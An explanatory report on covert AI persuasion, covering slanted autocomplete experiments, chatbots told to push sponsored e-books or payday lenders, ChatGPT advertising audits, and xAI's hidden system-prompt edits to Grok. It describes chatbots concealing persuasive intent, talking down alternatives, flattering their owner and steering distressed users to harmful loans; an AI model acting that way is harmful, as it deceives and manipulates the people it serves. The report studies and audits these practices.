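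A case from Armenia shows how easily a chatbot's own error can be mistaken for repeated propaganda. Hovhannisyan, Vardanyan and Grigoryan (2026), in *How AI models have become a new tool for disinformation in Armenia*, asked four chatbots whether internationally renowned artists had criticised the country's prime minister. Months earlier, fake videos had shown two rock stars doing so. The chatbots answered yes in 11 of 24 cases, and the fact-checkers took this as a sign that the videos had influenced them. But one answer named Serj Tankian, who was not one of those two stars. The fact-checkers found no such criticism by Tankian either, so that false answer may not have come from the videos.

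### Campaigns that want chatbots to mention them

Political campaigns in the United States have also begun to care what chatbots find. Carnegie Endowment (2026) cites a February poll in which 39% of US voters said they were likely to use chatbots to learn about candidates or elections. WTOP's *How AI is starting to influence political campaigns* (2026) describes CampSight, a tool that shows campaigns what chatbots say about them and what the chatbots leave out. The progressive group Run For Something created it after trying to find out what ChatGPT was saying about the roughly 400 candidates it had endorsed.

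Marketing firms see a business in shaping chatbots' answers. One firm estimated that people ask chatbots 650,000 political questions each week, according to NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems*. NOTUS reports that many strategists still don't consider this urgent, but a few say they have had some success in influencing the answers. Some also suspect that other organisations are quietly trying to do the same.

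A candidate who publishes a clear policy page under her own name is persuading openly, even if she wrote it mainly for chatbots. The persuasion becomes covert if her campaign puts the same text on a "local news" site that hides who runs it. Such a site would be hard to catch by source tracing because lists of propaganda outlets focus mainly on foreign states and would probably not include a new local one.

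### What chatbot makers can do

A chatbot maker can exclude known propaganda sites from search results. GDI tried this on Claude with a list of 191 sites. The sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers without the list and for one with it. But the number of answers that agreed with the contested claim changed little (10 without the list and 13 with it), although the test was too small to rule out a modest effect. The claims may have reached the model through other pages. Reporters Without Borders found that most chatbots still gave users material from Russian state outlets under EU sanctions, according to The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026).

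Filtering by claim as well as by site may work better than filtering by site alone. NewsGuard's *Two Data Filters Appear Able to Protect LLMs from Russian ‘Infection’* (2025) describes a test of a system that combined the company's ratings of 35,000 publishers with its database of false claims. When a question or answer matched a claim in the database, the system gave the model a prepared rebuttal. The leading chatbots repeated false claims in 20% of answers to 30 prompts, while the filtered system repeated none. NewsGuard sells both datasets, and the test gives little evidence of how the system would handle claims that nobody has yet debunked.

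The supply of good sources also matters. FDD's *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026) notes that many quality newspapers charge for access or block AI crawlers, while state media are free. It recommends that chatbot makers give state-controlled outlets less weight and that government buyers demand data on which sources chatbots cite. Alyukov and colleagues suggest that search engines work with news organisations to fill data voids, and warn the chatbot when a search falls into one.

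Training data is harder to clean, because most copies are on sites that don't appear on any list of official outlets. Waight and colleagues cite research suggesting that developers cannot easily remove the influence of particular texts after training without damaging the model.

When reliable coverage is missing, a chatbot can at least tell the user. When GDI asked whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, Mistral's eight answers ranged from finding no evidence of the capture to stating it as fact. Claude repeated the Russian claim but attributed it to Russia's defence ministry, and said it had found only Russian state media reports and no independent confirmation.

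## Autocomplete that favours one side of an argument

Autocomplete puts an operator's text inside the user's writing. Programs such as Gmail and Google Docs predict how a sentence will continue, and the user can accept the prediction with a keystroke. If the predictions favour one side of an argument, she may argue for that side under her own name, and may come to believe it.

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people in the United States to write a short post on whether social media is good for society, and gave some of them an assistant with hidden instructions to argue one side (*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, 2023). Afterwards, 45% of those whose assistant argued in favour said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone.

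*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) reports two later experiments by several of the same researchers, with 2,582 people in total. They preregistered both, meaning they recorded their plans in advance.

### Two experiments with a slanted assistant

In *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, Dolan (2026) describes a study in which researchers built a writing program that worked much like an ordinary word processor. In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised testing in education. One group wrote unaided. Another had autocomplete from OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which the researchers had set to favour testing. As this group typed, suggestions of about 24 words appeared, which they could accept with the tab key. A third group had no autocomplete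 but read a fixed list of the model's arguments before writing. Everyone then took a survey that included unrelated questions to disguise its purpose.

The second experiment had 1,097 participants, who wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms or fracking. This time the suggestions came from GPT-4 and leaned liberal or conservative depending on the subject. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* describes a participant typing "In my view" and the assistant continuing that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment. The researchers had asked for participants' opinions weeks earlier, so they could measure how much each person's views changed.

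Participants gave their opinions on a scale from 1 (no) to 5 (yes), with 3 meaning "not sure". In the first experiment, those who used the slanted assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its side than those who wrote alone, or about an eighth of the scale's length. This average difference could mean that half the participants moved by one point or that a few moved much further. In the second experiment, participants with the assistant also moved towards its side, while the control group did not move.

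About three-quarters of the participants who had the slanted assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", and most denied that it had influenced them. In 2023, Jakesch and colleagues found that only 10% of participants noticed an imbalance when the assistant supported their opinion, compared with 30% when it contradicted them, which suggests that a slant is hardest to see when the user shares it. An operator that waits for complaints will therefore hear least from the people whose views the tool reinforces.

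### Why writing with suggestions differs from reading them

Autocomplete shifted attitudes more than the fixed list of arguments did. Williams-Ceci and colleagues conclude that it influences people partly because they work the slanted views into their own text. The comparison doesn't isolate the act of writing, because participants saw the list before the essay, while the suggestions kept appearing as they wrote. But it is evidence against the simplest explanation, that participants had merely learned new arguments.

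A second result seems to count against this conclusion. Around 30% of the participants with autocomplete accepted none of the suggested words, and their attitudes shifted too. Because they chose to refuse the suggestions, comparing them with the control group is less reliable than comparing the randomly assigned groups. However, people who disagreed with the assistant in 2023 accepted fewer suggestions. If the same was true in 2026, those who refused probably started further from the assistant's side, which would make a shift towards it harder to detect.

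Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, offer an explanation for how a rejected suggestion can still have an effect. They interviewed 19 people who had just written with a slanted assistant, replaying each session to help them remember what they had been thinking. They also analysed logs from 1,291 of the 2023 sessions.

They describe a three-step process. First, a suggestion appears when the writer pauses for about two seconds, often while she is working out what to say next, and she reads it instead. "I'm not in my head thinking. I'm reading," one participant said. Next, she asks herself whether she agrees with the suggestion, which takes less effort than forming her own view. Finally, if she accepts it, she rewords it and adds examples from her own life, but usually keeps the underlying idea. One participant who had planned to write mostly about the benefits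 of social media accepted critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong".

Two others disliked the assistant's suggestions and wrote rebuttals. They kept their opinions, but the suggestions had still determined what they wrote about.

In the logs, the odds that a topic appeared in an essay were roughly four times as high when the writer had seen at least one suggestion on it. If 20% of writers would have mentioned loneliness without suggestions, four times the odds would raise that to about 50%. When Bhat and colleagues counted only words that participants had typed themselves, the odds were still 65% higher, which would raise 20% to about 29%.

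These figures probably overstate the effect, because autocomplete continues what the writer has already typed. Someone who has just mentioned loneliness is likely to get a suggestion about loneliness. The differences between the randomly assigned groups are better evidence. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and isolation, while people with the favourable one wrote more about friends, family and global connections. Both groups covered a narrower range of ideas than people who wrote alone. Participants took about 31% of their text from the assistant but finished only about 7.5% sooner.

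Williams-Ceci gave Dolan three possible explanations for how writing a slanted essay changes the writer's opinion, but the experiments were not designed to tell them apart. People may adjust the attitude they report to match what they wrote (cognitive dissonance), or infer their opinion from their own words (self-perception). The assistant's points may also come to mind more easily when they answer the survey (biased scanning). How long the effect lasts may depend on which explanation is right, since a shift caused by biased scanning might fade as other arguments come back to mind. The researchers measured only the short-term effect.

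### Why general warnings failed

In the second experiment, the researchers told some participants before they wrote, and others afterwards, that the assistant was biased. Neither message reduced the shift. Williams-Ceci had expected the advance warning to help, because similar warnings have helped people resist misinformation.

One likely reason for the difference is that a slanted suggestion may contain nothing false. The slant comes from the arguments the assistant leaves out, and a general warning does not supply them. A debriefing has the further disadvantage that it comes after the user has made the argument in her own words.

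General disclaimers also failed to make people edit more carefully. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 669 people wrote political paragraphs and then edited AI versions of them. Some saw a pop-up with a message such as "AI tends to make your political opinion seem more extreme", which they had to acknowledge twice. They edited the AI's text no more often than people who saw no pop-up, and were just as likely to prefer it to their own writing.

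Some disclosures have reduced persuasion in other settings, and Williams-Ceci wonders whether a warning about autocomplete has to appear alongside each suggestion. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes a similar display, which shows writers how closely their text resembles the AI's while they work. Participants used it to decide when to paraphrase. But the interviews on reactive writing showed that paraphrasing can leave the AI's idea in place, so a low similarity score could be falsely reassuring.

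Changing when suggestions appear may be more promising. Bhat and colleagues propose showing inline suggestions only when the writer's direction is already clear, and moving those that introduce new ideas to a sidebar. Mor Naaman, a co-author of both 2026 autocomplete papers, told Science News that he writes down his own thoughts before asking AI for help. Both ideas would let the writer think first, but no experiment on attitudes supports either.

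### From the experiment to an ordinary inbox

The experiments show what a slanted writing assistant can do, but not that any company offers one. The researchers chose a strong slant and asked every participant to write about a contested issue. Most everyday autocomplete finishes sentences about meetings, deliveries and weekend plans, which usually don't involve political opinions. Many tools also suggest only a few words at a time. *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024), a study of word-level suggestions, cites earlier evidence that longer suggestions may more strongly influence the opinions people express.

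However, the effect appeared across several subjects, including the death penalty, on which many people have long-held views. Participants also used the assistant for only one essay, whereas people may use the same email program every day for years. Repeated use could strengthen the effect, or users could learn to ignore the suggestions.

Naaman points out that 20,000 people in Pennsylvania can decide an election. That is a fair reason to care about small average effects, but the experiments measured opinions on policies, not votes. To change the result, an operator would also need enough undecided voters to write about politics with its tool.

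Ordinary models can alter a writer's apparent opinion even when nobody has told them to. In their main study, Röttger and colleagues gave Claude, DeepSeek and ChatGPT the views of 1,501 British writers and asked the models to express those views in a paragraph. The writers could edit the paragraph until it reflected their opinion, but they made edits only 23% of the time. Other people, who did not know which paragraphs involved AI, rated the writers' opinions as 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale when AI had helped.

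*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) found a drift in the opposite direction. When 100 people wrote about whether money leads to happiness, extensive use of the model was associated with a nearly 70% increase in essays that took no side. The tasks may explain the contrast, since the British writers had already stated an opinion for the model to expand, while heavy users in this experiment often left the model to answer the question. Participants also chose how much to rely on the model, so the heavy users may have cared less about the subject to begin with.

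Both experiments involved longer passages of AI text rather than autocomplete, and neither tested whether writers changed their minds. The slants appear to be unintended, which makes them bias rather than covert manipulation. An auditor would still have to distinguish a deliberate slant from the bias found in ordinary models.

### What an outside auditor could measure

An outsider can run a black-box audit of a real writing tool by repeatedly typing the start of a sentence about a contested issue and recording the suggestions. Haak and Schaer (2022) did something similar with Google's search suggestions in *Auditing Search Query Suggestion Bias Through Recursive Algorithm Interrogation*. They started with the names of 55 German politicians, added each letter of the alphabet in turn, and then entered every suggestion as a new search, down to eight levels. A single search shows at most ten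 suggestions, but they collected 21,407 in two days. An auditor of a writing tool could accept each suggestion and record the next one, to map the essays the tool leads people towards.

The auditor would need to vary the drafts, because suggestions for one-sided drafts might match the writer's opinion and hide the slant. While preparing the 2023 experiment, Jakesch and colleagues found that the model's suggestions tended to follow the writer's view when the writer argued strongly against the intended side. They had to insert a second hidden instruction just before the writer's latest sentence. Even then, 86% of the full sentences the model suggested supported the intended side, but only 62% did when it completed a sentence the participant had begun.

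A slant as strong as the one in the experiments should become obvious within a few dozen suggestions, but a 60–40 split would take about 200 to distinguish reliably from an even one. Rival tools and unaided writers would provide a better baseline than an even split, because people writing alone in 2023 criticised social media in 38% of their sentences and praised it in 28%. Even a clear difference from that baseline would not show that someone intended it. Haak and Schaer cite research showing that people can manipulate search suggestions without leaving any sign in the suggestions.

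Outsiders could also test whether autocomplete changes opinions by recruiting volunteers and randomly turning it on or off for each person. The 2023 shift was about a fifth of a standard deviation, a measure of how much opinions vary between people. Reliably detecting a shift of that size takes about 400 people in each group, and a shift half that size takes about 1,600.

Normally, only the vendor can see the hidden instructions, how suggestions vary between users, and how often people write about contested issues. It can also record rejected suggestions, which may influence what someone writes next but do not appear in the finished text.

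The 2023 experiment logged every suggestion, acceptance and edit. A vendor with similar records could count how often its suggestions favoured each side of a contested subject, and publish the totals without revealing anyone's emails. To learn whether users had changed their minds, it would still have to survey them or let outside researchers do so.

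## Shopping chatbots that promote sponsored products

An operator has a more obvious motive to slant a shopping assistant than a writing tool, because sponsors will pay for sales. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) measured how much telling a chatbot to promote certain products changed what people chose, and how many people noticed.

### Five ways to promote an e-book

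The researchers recruited 2,012 people in the United States who regularly read e-books and asked each to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles. Participants believed they would receive the book they chose. The software secretly marked a random fifth of the titles it retrieved as sponsored, so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

One group used an ordinary search page that listed sponsored titles first without disclosing this. The other four groups talked to a chatbot running on one of five models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. In the chat placement group, the chatbot showed sponsored books first but described every book neutrally. In the active persuasion group, it had instructions to persuade people to choose the sponsored books. A fourth group faced the same persuasion, but received a warning beforehand and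 saw a "Sponsored" label beside each promoted title. In the last group, the chatbot had instructions to persuade subtly and hide its intent.

| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Search placement | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat placement | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Active persuasion | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Active persuasion with warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 9.5% |

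Replacing the search page with a chatbot made little difference, since the 4.4-point gap could easily be due to chance. Instructing the chatbot to persuade had a large effect. The researchers found no significant differences between the five models.

The models praised nearly every sponsored book and talked down the alternatives by adding caveats or giving them short, flat descriptions. They rarely made things up. Conversations in which they talked down the alternatives more were more likely to end in a sponsored choice, as were those in which they tailored the pitch to the reader's tastes. These are correlations, because the models chose their own tactics.

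Descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer on average, or 29 words longer when the model was hiding its intent. An outside auditor could look for the same imbalance in a real shopping assistant's replies, but would not know which products had sponsors.

### What the detection score measures

After choosing a book, participants said whether they had noticed any bias. Those who said yes then named the books they thought the system was promoting. Detection accuracy is the share of the named books that were sponsored, so someone who named two books and was right about one scored 50%. Anyone who reported no bias scored zero.

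The average therefore depends on both how many people noticed the bias and how accurately they identified the books it favored. In the active persuasion group, only 22.3% noticed any bias, but about 80% of the books they named were sponsored. Multiplying these two figures gives the 17.9% in the table.

The score is harder to interpret for the group that saw labels. A participant could notice every label and still score zero because she saw no bias in a chatbot that disclosed its sponsors. Salvi and colleagues suspect that many participants did not connect the labels with the question about bias. The 35.1% therefore probably understates how many people knew which books had sponsors.

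This group's choices are better evidence about labels. More than half still picked a sponsored book, and the 5.7-point drop from the unlabelled group was not statistically significant. With about 400 people in each group, the experiment cannot rule out a true reduction of around 12 points, but even that would have left most of the effect in place. The two groups also took part in separate studies, in January and February 2026.

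### A book or a dollar

To test whether the chatbot had talked people into books they did not want, the researchers offered each participant a dollar instead of the book. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant difference between groups. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the models had created genuine interest, since people who had given in to pressure should have taken the money more often.

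This is only partly reassuring. Most people in every group preferred a dollar to a book from a catalogue with an average price of $7.40, so many cannot have cared much about their choice. Someone who kept a sponsored book might have preferred another if the chatbot had described it fairly. The sponsored books were also as good as the rest on average, because the researchers assigned sponsorship at random within lists of readers' favourites, but a real sponsor's product may be worse or more expensive than its rivals.

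The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and let people choose again. The share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in all three persuasion groups, by 3.2 points with chat placement, and by 1.2 points with search, which was not statistically significant. Only about a third had originally kept their book, so a 5-point fall is equivalent to roughly one in seven of them changing their minds. Most people stood by their choice, but some objected to how the chatbot had influenced it.

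The fall was just as large among people who had seen labels all along. They may not have realized from the labels how hard the chatbot was pushing the books. They may also have reacted to the debriefing's description of the experiment as a study of manipulation.

### The price of concealment

Hiding its intent made the chatbot less persuasive. Active persuasion raised the share of sponsored choices by 34 percentage points over chat placement, while concealed persuasion raised it by only 14, about 60% less. Detection accuracy fell by slightly less than half. The models became subtler partly by dropping tactics associated with success, such as giving perfunctory descriptions of the alternatives.

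An operator that cared only about immediate sales would have little reason to accept this loss, because nearly four in five people noticed nothing even without concealment. An operator that feared a scandal might accept it, but 14.6% of the group whose chatbot concealed its promotion still reported bias. In a product with millions of users, that would be a lot of suspicious customers.

### When the promoted option is bad for the user

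Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied AI assistants that steer users towards harmful options in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*. They gave 233 participants hypothetical financial or emotional problems, each with one good option and three harmful ones. The harmful purchases included nonexistent products and products that would make the buyer dependent on them. Participants rated the options before and after talking to a neutral assistant, an assistant with a hidden aim, or one with a hidden aim and a set of psychological tactics.

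With either manipulative assistant, people switched to a harmful option in about 60% of the financial cases. The paper gives two figures for the neutral assistant, 35.8% in its abstract and 28.3% in its results section. Both are high for an assistant that was trying to help, which suggests that some scenarios were hard to judge, but both are well below 60%. For the emotional problems, the rates were about 42% with the manipulative assistants and 13% with the neutral one.

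The tactics made little difference to how many people switched, which fits the Google DeepMind experiments, where more manipulative tactics did not reliably bring more success. But the tactics may have made people more likely to suspect the assistant. In the financial scenarios, 28.9% of people who used the assistant with tactics mentioned signs of a hidden motive without being asked, compared with 13.2% of those who used the assistant that had only the aim.

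No one in this study stood to lose money, and the researchers excluded people at risk of distress. The results show that people will follow bad advice in a hypothetical exercise, but they are a poor guide to how often real customers would follow it when their own money was at stake.

### Product placement in ordinary replies

A chatbot can also promote products in conversations that are not about shopping. University of Michigan researchers tested this in *GenAI Advertising* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2024), later retitled *Ads that Talk Back*. They built a chatbot that resembled ChatGPT and gave it to 179 people for tasks such as writing a story, planning meals or drafting a cover letter. Some participants saw no ads. For the others, the software inferred their interests from the chat and prompted the model to work a suitable product into its replies. Half of these participants also saw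 a small "Sponsored" link in the bottom right corner of each reply that contained an ad.

Across the groups shown ads, between 67% and 88% of participants noticed products or brands, but fewer recognised them as advertising. One participant, whose story mentioned Marvel, thought the reference was simply relevant. Participants rated replies from the more capable of the two models as more helpful and credible when they contained unlabelled ads than when they contained no ads. Once participants learned about the ads, many called the practice manipulative and intrusive.

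About half of the people who had the "Sponsored" link did not notice it, and no more than four clicked on it. More people asked the chatbot about the ads or told it to stop showing them than clicked the link. A bigger label might make people notice the link, but in the e-book experiment most people chose sponsored books even with prominent labels and a warning.

Standard tests of a model's abilities would probably not expose such a system. The advertising instructions changed the model's scores by less than one percentage point in maths and reading, and by less than three in coding and general knowledge. The study did not measure whether anyone bought the products. Its chatbot advertised at every remotely relevant opportunity, and a company that advertised less often might annoy its users less and be harder to catch.

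### Chatbot advertising in late 2026

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT on 9 February 2026, for some US users of its free plan and its cheapest paid plan, Go, according to Axios' *OpenAI tests ads in ChatGPT* (2026). By 21 October, ads were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. Kitson's *ChatGPT shows adverts for a quarter of commercial search queries* (2026) reports that the marketing company SE Ranking tried 50,000 commercial prompts in ChatGPT and saw ads on 25–30% of them.

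OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* states that ads do not influence answers, a rule it calls "answer independence". The company also promises to label ads and separate them visually from the answer. The ads appear below the answer on a grey background, labelled "Sponsored". Pixel Envy's *Ads in Artificial Intelligence* calls them "barely-distinguished" and notes that Google's search ads once had a coloured background, which gradually faded to white.

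A separate system selects ChatGPT's ads. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes how this system turns the conversation into search queries to find possible ads, while a language model interprets the chat and nominates candidates. Advertisers compete in an auction that weighs relevance as well as price. The advertising system must therefore receive information about the conversation, but OpenAI promises that nothing from that system affects the answer.

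If OpenAI keeps that promise, its ads are open advertising, and the 61.2% from the e-book experiment does not predict their effect. They are closer to chat placement, which barely changed what people chose. In September, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of Sponsored Agents, chatbots that speak for a business and open when a user clicks its ad. This newer format is more like the persuasion groups. The user can see whom the agent represents, but the e-book experiment suggests that knowing about a sponsor does not make people much harder to persuade.

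Other companies have set different limits on advertising in their AI products. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) compared their official positions in May. Microsoft said it kept paid ads separate from Copilot's answers, and Anthropic's Claude carried no ads. Google allowed ads above, below and, in some markets, inside its AI search summaries. Meta said it might use people's conversations with its AI to choose ads elsewhere on its platforms. The paper found no publicly documented product that auctioned ad space within the generated text.

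Companies set these policies and can revise them. OpenAI changed its advertising rules four times between March and August and now allows some health and finance ads, according to *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026).

### Who checks the answers

Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them* describes the first detailed outside audit of ChatGPT's ads, conducted by Lurie, Encarnación, Friedler and Metaxa. They created 91 accounts that simulated users of different incomes and ethnic groups, held more than 127,000 conversations and collected 3,602 ads. The ads were clearly separate from the text of the answers, as OpenAI had promised.

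Accounts that simulated people in poorer areas saw more ads. The odds of seeing one fell by about 2% for each additional $1,000 of median household income, so a $50,000 increase would cut the odds by nearly two-thirds. The reason is unclear from the audit. Advertisers might have targeted poorer customers, or the simulated users might have talked about different things.

*ChatGPT Ads gains IAS brand safety measurement in closed pilot* (Rijo, 2026) describes reports that Integral Ad Science, a company that examines where ads appear, began providing to a small group of ChatGPT advertisers in October. Brands can use these reports to check whether their ads appear beside suitable conversations, but the reports don't show users whether an answer favours the brand.

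Researchers outside OpenAI could test whether advertising influences ChatGPT's recommendations. OpenAI lets people on the free plan turn off ads in exchange for fewer daily messages, so a researcher could ask the same shopping questions with ads on and off and count how often the answers recommend advertisers. This would miss favouritism that applied to every account. Tracking how often ChatGPT recommended a company before and after its first ad campaign there could reveal such favouritism, but companies often advertise when they launch a product, and press coverage of the launch could also increase recommendations.

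### Asking for a comparison table

Users may be able to undo some of the steering themselves. In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated an experiment by Wu and colleagues in which a travel assistant's system prompt included instructions to favour certain airlines. For a user who wanted to fly to Mumbai, the assistant could choose between two comparable flights, a sponsored one at $1,200–1,500 and another at $500–700. Ten open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, recommended the sponsored flight in 46.9% of trials on average. Two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, did so in 53%.

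The researchers then added a sentence to the user's message, asking the assistant to list every flight in a neutral comparison table before picking the cheapest acceptable one. Sponsored recommendations fell to 1% for the open-weight models and to zero for the OpenAI models. Estimates of the open-weight models' original rate ranged from 47% to 71% depending on the automated judge, but with the table request all three judges' estimates were below 2%.

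The table may matter less than the paper's title suggests, because the prompt also included an instruction to choose on price. Another prompt, which asked for the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule but no table, cut sponsored recommendations to 2.4% for the open-weight models and 6.5% for the OpenAI ones. Giving the assistant a clear criterion seems to help more than asking it to act as an independent adviser, which left rates of 20.1% and 16.5%.

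Price was enough to compare the flights because they were otherwise similar. It would be less useful for choosing a novel, a doctor or a pension, where the assistant has to judge quality and could slant the entries in the table. The test also gave the model both flights and their prices, whereas a real operator could control which products the assistant retrieves and so keep a cheaper one out of the table. The researchers did not test the leading closed models of 2026, or a system prompt written to resist such requests.

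The defence also depends on the user suspecting something before she asks for a table, and someone who thinks she has already decided has little reason to ask. In a related test where the user had already named the airline she wanted to book, GPT-4o brought up a sponsored alternative in 79 of 100 trials. In 71% of those, it did not clearly disclose the sponsorship.

Maier and colleagues are most worried about people who are unable to shop around. In another test, the system prompt told the assistant to promote payday lenders, which offer small, expensive short-term loans, and the user described financial distress. The two OpenAI models promoted the lenders in all 200 trials, and the open-weight models did so in 958 of 1,000. The researchers did not try the table request in this test. They argue that it would do little to help someone who needs money immediately, and that developers would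 have to train models to refuse such promotions.

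## Political steering by a chatbot's operator

An operator can instruct an assistant to favour a political claim, just as it can instruct one to favour an airline. In May 2025, someone at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, added a political instruction to the system prompt of its chatbot, Grok. For several hours, Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. The phrase refers to the unfounded claim that white South Africans, especially farmers, are victims of genocide. South Africa's government strongly denies the claim.

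### Grok in May 2025

Grok replies publicly on Musk's social network, X, when a user mentions it in a post. xAI later said Grok was changed at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on Wednesday, 14 May. That day, a baseball podcast asked Grok for a player's statistics. According to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025), Grok gave them and then began a monologue about attacks on white farmers. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* describes similar replies to questions about a pitcher's salary and about cuts to Medicaid, the US health programme for people on low incomes.

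Users noticed because the replies were so out of place. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, sent Grok a photo from a dog show with the question "is this true?", and Grok replied that the claim of white genocide was "highly controversial". In *Elon Musk’s AI company says Grok chatbot focus on South Africa...* (2025), an Associated Press report published by Arab News, Golbeck said that a chatbot's answers normally vary, but these kept making nearly identical points. Golbeck concluded that someone had hard-coded the response and made it appear far more often than intended. If so, the instruction might have lasted much longer had it applied only to questions about South Africa.

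When Zeynep Tufekci, a social scientist, asked Grok what had happened, it produced what looked like the text of the new instruction. Platformer warned that chatbots can invent such text. Two computer scientists had a better reason to suspect the system prompt: editing it is the obvious way to change a chatbot's output quickly if you don't care about side effects.

xAI confirmed the suspicion late on Thursday. It announced that an employee had made an "unauthorized modification" that "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". By then someone had deleted many of the replies, which left outsiders with less to study. The company did not name the employee. Musk had often repeated claims of this kind, and the US government had just admitted a small group of white South Africans as refugees, but neither fact shows who wanted the change. It could have been the operator's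 own policy or the work of one insider.

It was the second such incident that year. In February, X users had found that an instruction in the system prompt stopped Grok from naming Musk or Donald Trump as prominent spreaders of misinformation. xAI blamed an employee recently hired from OpenAI and reversed the change. That instruction was better suited to covert manipulation, because an answer that leaves out two names can look normal.

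### What became of the promised remedies

After the May incident, xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where developers share code, and to stop employees from changing them without review. It also promised a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock. xAI published the first prompts that Thursday. They included instructions to be "extremely skeptical" and not to "blindly defer to mainstream authority or media".

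Less than two months later, a worse failure tested these promises. At about 11 p.m. on 7 July, xAI updated some code used by the X version of Grok, which then made antisemitic remarks, praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI said it noticed the problem the next morning. It paused Grok's replies that evening, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). If xAI reviewed the update before releasing it, the review failed to stop it, and the monitoring took most of a day to have an effect.

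xAI blamed several lines in Grok's instructions, including one telling it that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The independent AI researcher Simon Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, pointed out that this line did not appear anywhere in the history of the published prompts. Two days earlier, Willison had read the published version and picked out two other lines as the likely cause. The incomplete record had led a careful reader to the wrong text.

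Probably nobody at xAI wanted Grok to praise Hitler, so the episode is better evidence about the company's safeguards than about covert manipulation. The prompt may not fully explain what happened. Ian Bicking, whom Willison quotes, doubted that a few lines in a prompt could have pushed another company's model into racism, and suspected that xAI had been less careful about safety in general.

That same week, users noticed that a new version, Grok 4, sometimes searched X for Musk's posts before answering a controversial question. One search looked for his posts about Israel, Palestine, Hamas or Gaza. xAI explained that the model had reasoned that it had no opinions of its own, so it looked for those of the company or its owner. If that explanation is right, Grok was deferring to Musk without being told to, and someone reading the prompt would have found nothing to object to. Users found out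 because the software displayed the searches. xAI then added a line to the prompt telling Grok to rely on its "independent analysis", and published the change.

The published prompts made one good investigation possible. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* describes how, in September 2025, reporters put 41 political questions to Grok repeatedly, each time with the system prompt from a different date. With the 11 July prompt, the answers had moved right on more than half the questions, mostly those about government and the economy, but still leaned left on abortion and discrimination. A business version without these prompts gave more neutral answers, much like those of ChatGPT or Gemini, which is good evidence that the prompts caused the shift.

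Some of the changes followed complaints from Musk. In June, Grok told a user that right-wing violence in the United States tended to be deadlier. Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix. On 6 July, xAI instructed Grok to give "politically incorrect" answers. When the reporters asked which side had been more violent since 2016, Grok now named the left.

This was political steering by an operator, but it was only partly covert, because Musk had complained in public and xAI had published at least some of the prompts. Still, someone who asked Grok about political violence that week without having read the complaints or the prompts could not tell from the answer that an instruction had influenced it.

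In November 2025, Grok began to praise Musk extravagantly, calling him "the single greatest person in modern history" in one reply. Engadget's *Elon Musk blames 'adversarial prompting' after Grok spewed embarrassing, sycophantic praise* reports that xAI deleted the most embarrassing posts while Musk blamed users for manipulating the chatbot, even though many of their questions seemed straightforward. The cause remains unclear.

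These edits do not seem to have made Grok reliably conservative. In a 2026 Washington Post test of leading chatbots, Grok's answers skewed left more often than not, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. The test used different questions from the 2025 analysis, so it does not show that the earlier shift had disappeared.

Future of Life Institute's *System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found that by November 2025, xAI's repository of published prompts covered several versions of Grok, including the one that replies on X, and that the company was updating it regularly. In July 2026, the institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, gave xAI an F overall and a D for information sharing in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). The D combines ten indicators, so it is a poor guide to whether the published prompts are still complete.

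### Eight weeks of stealth persuasion

In May 2025, Platformer expected later attempts to be subtler and more relevant to what the user had asked. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested how well this would work. They studied stealth persuasion, in which a chatbot argues for a position during conversations about other topics without saying that it is doing so.

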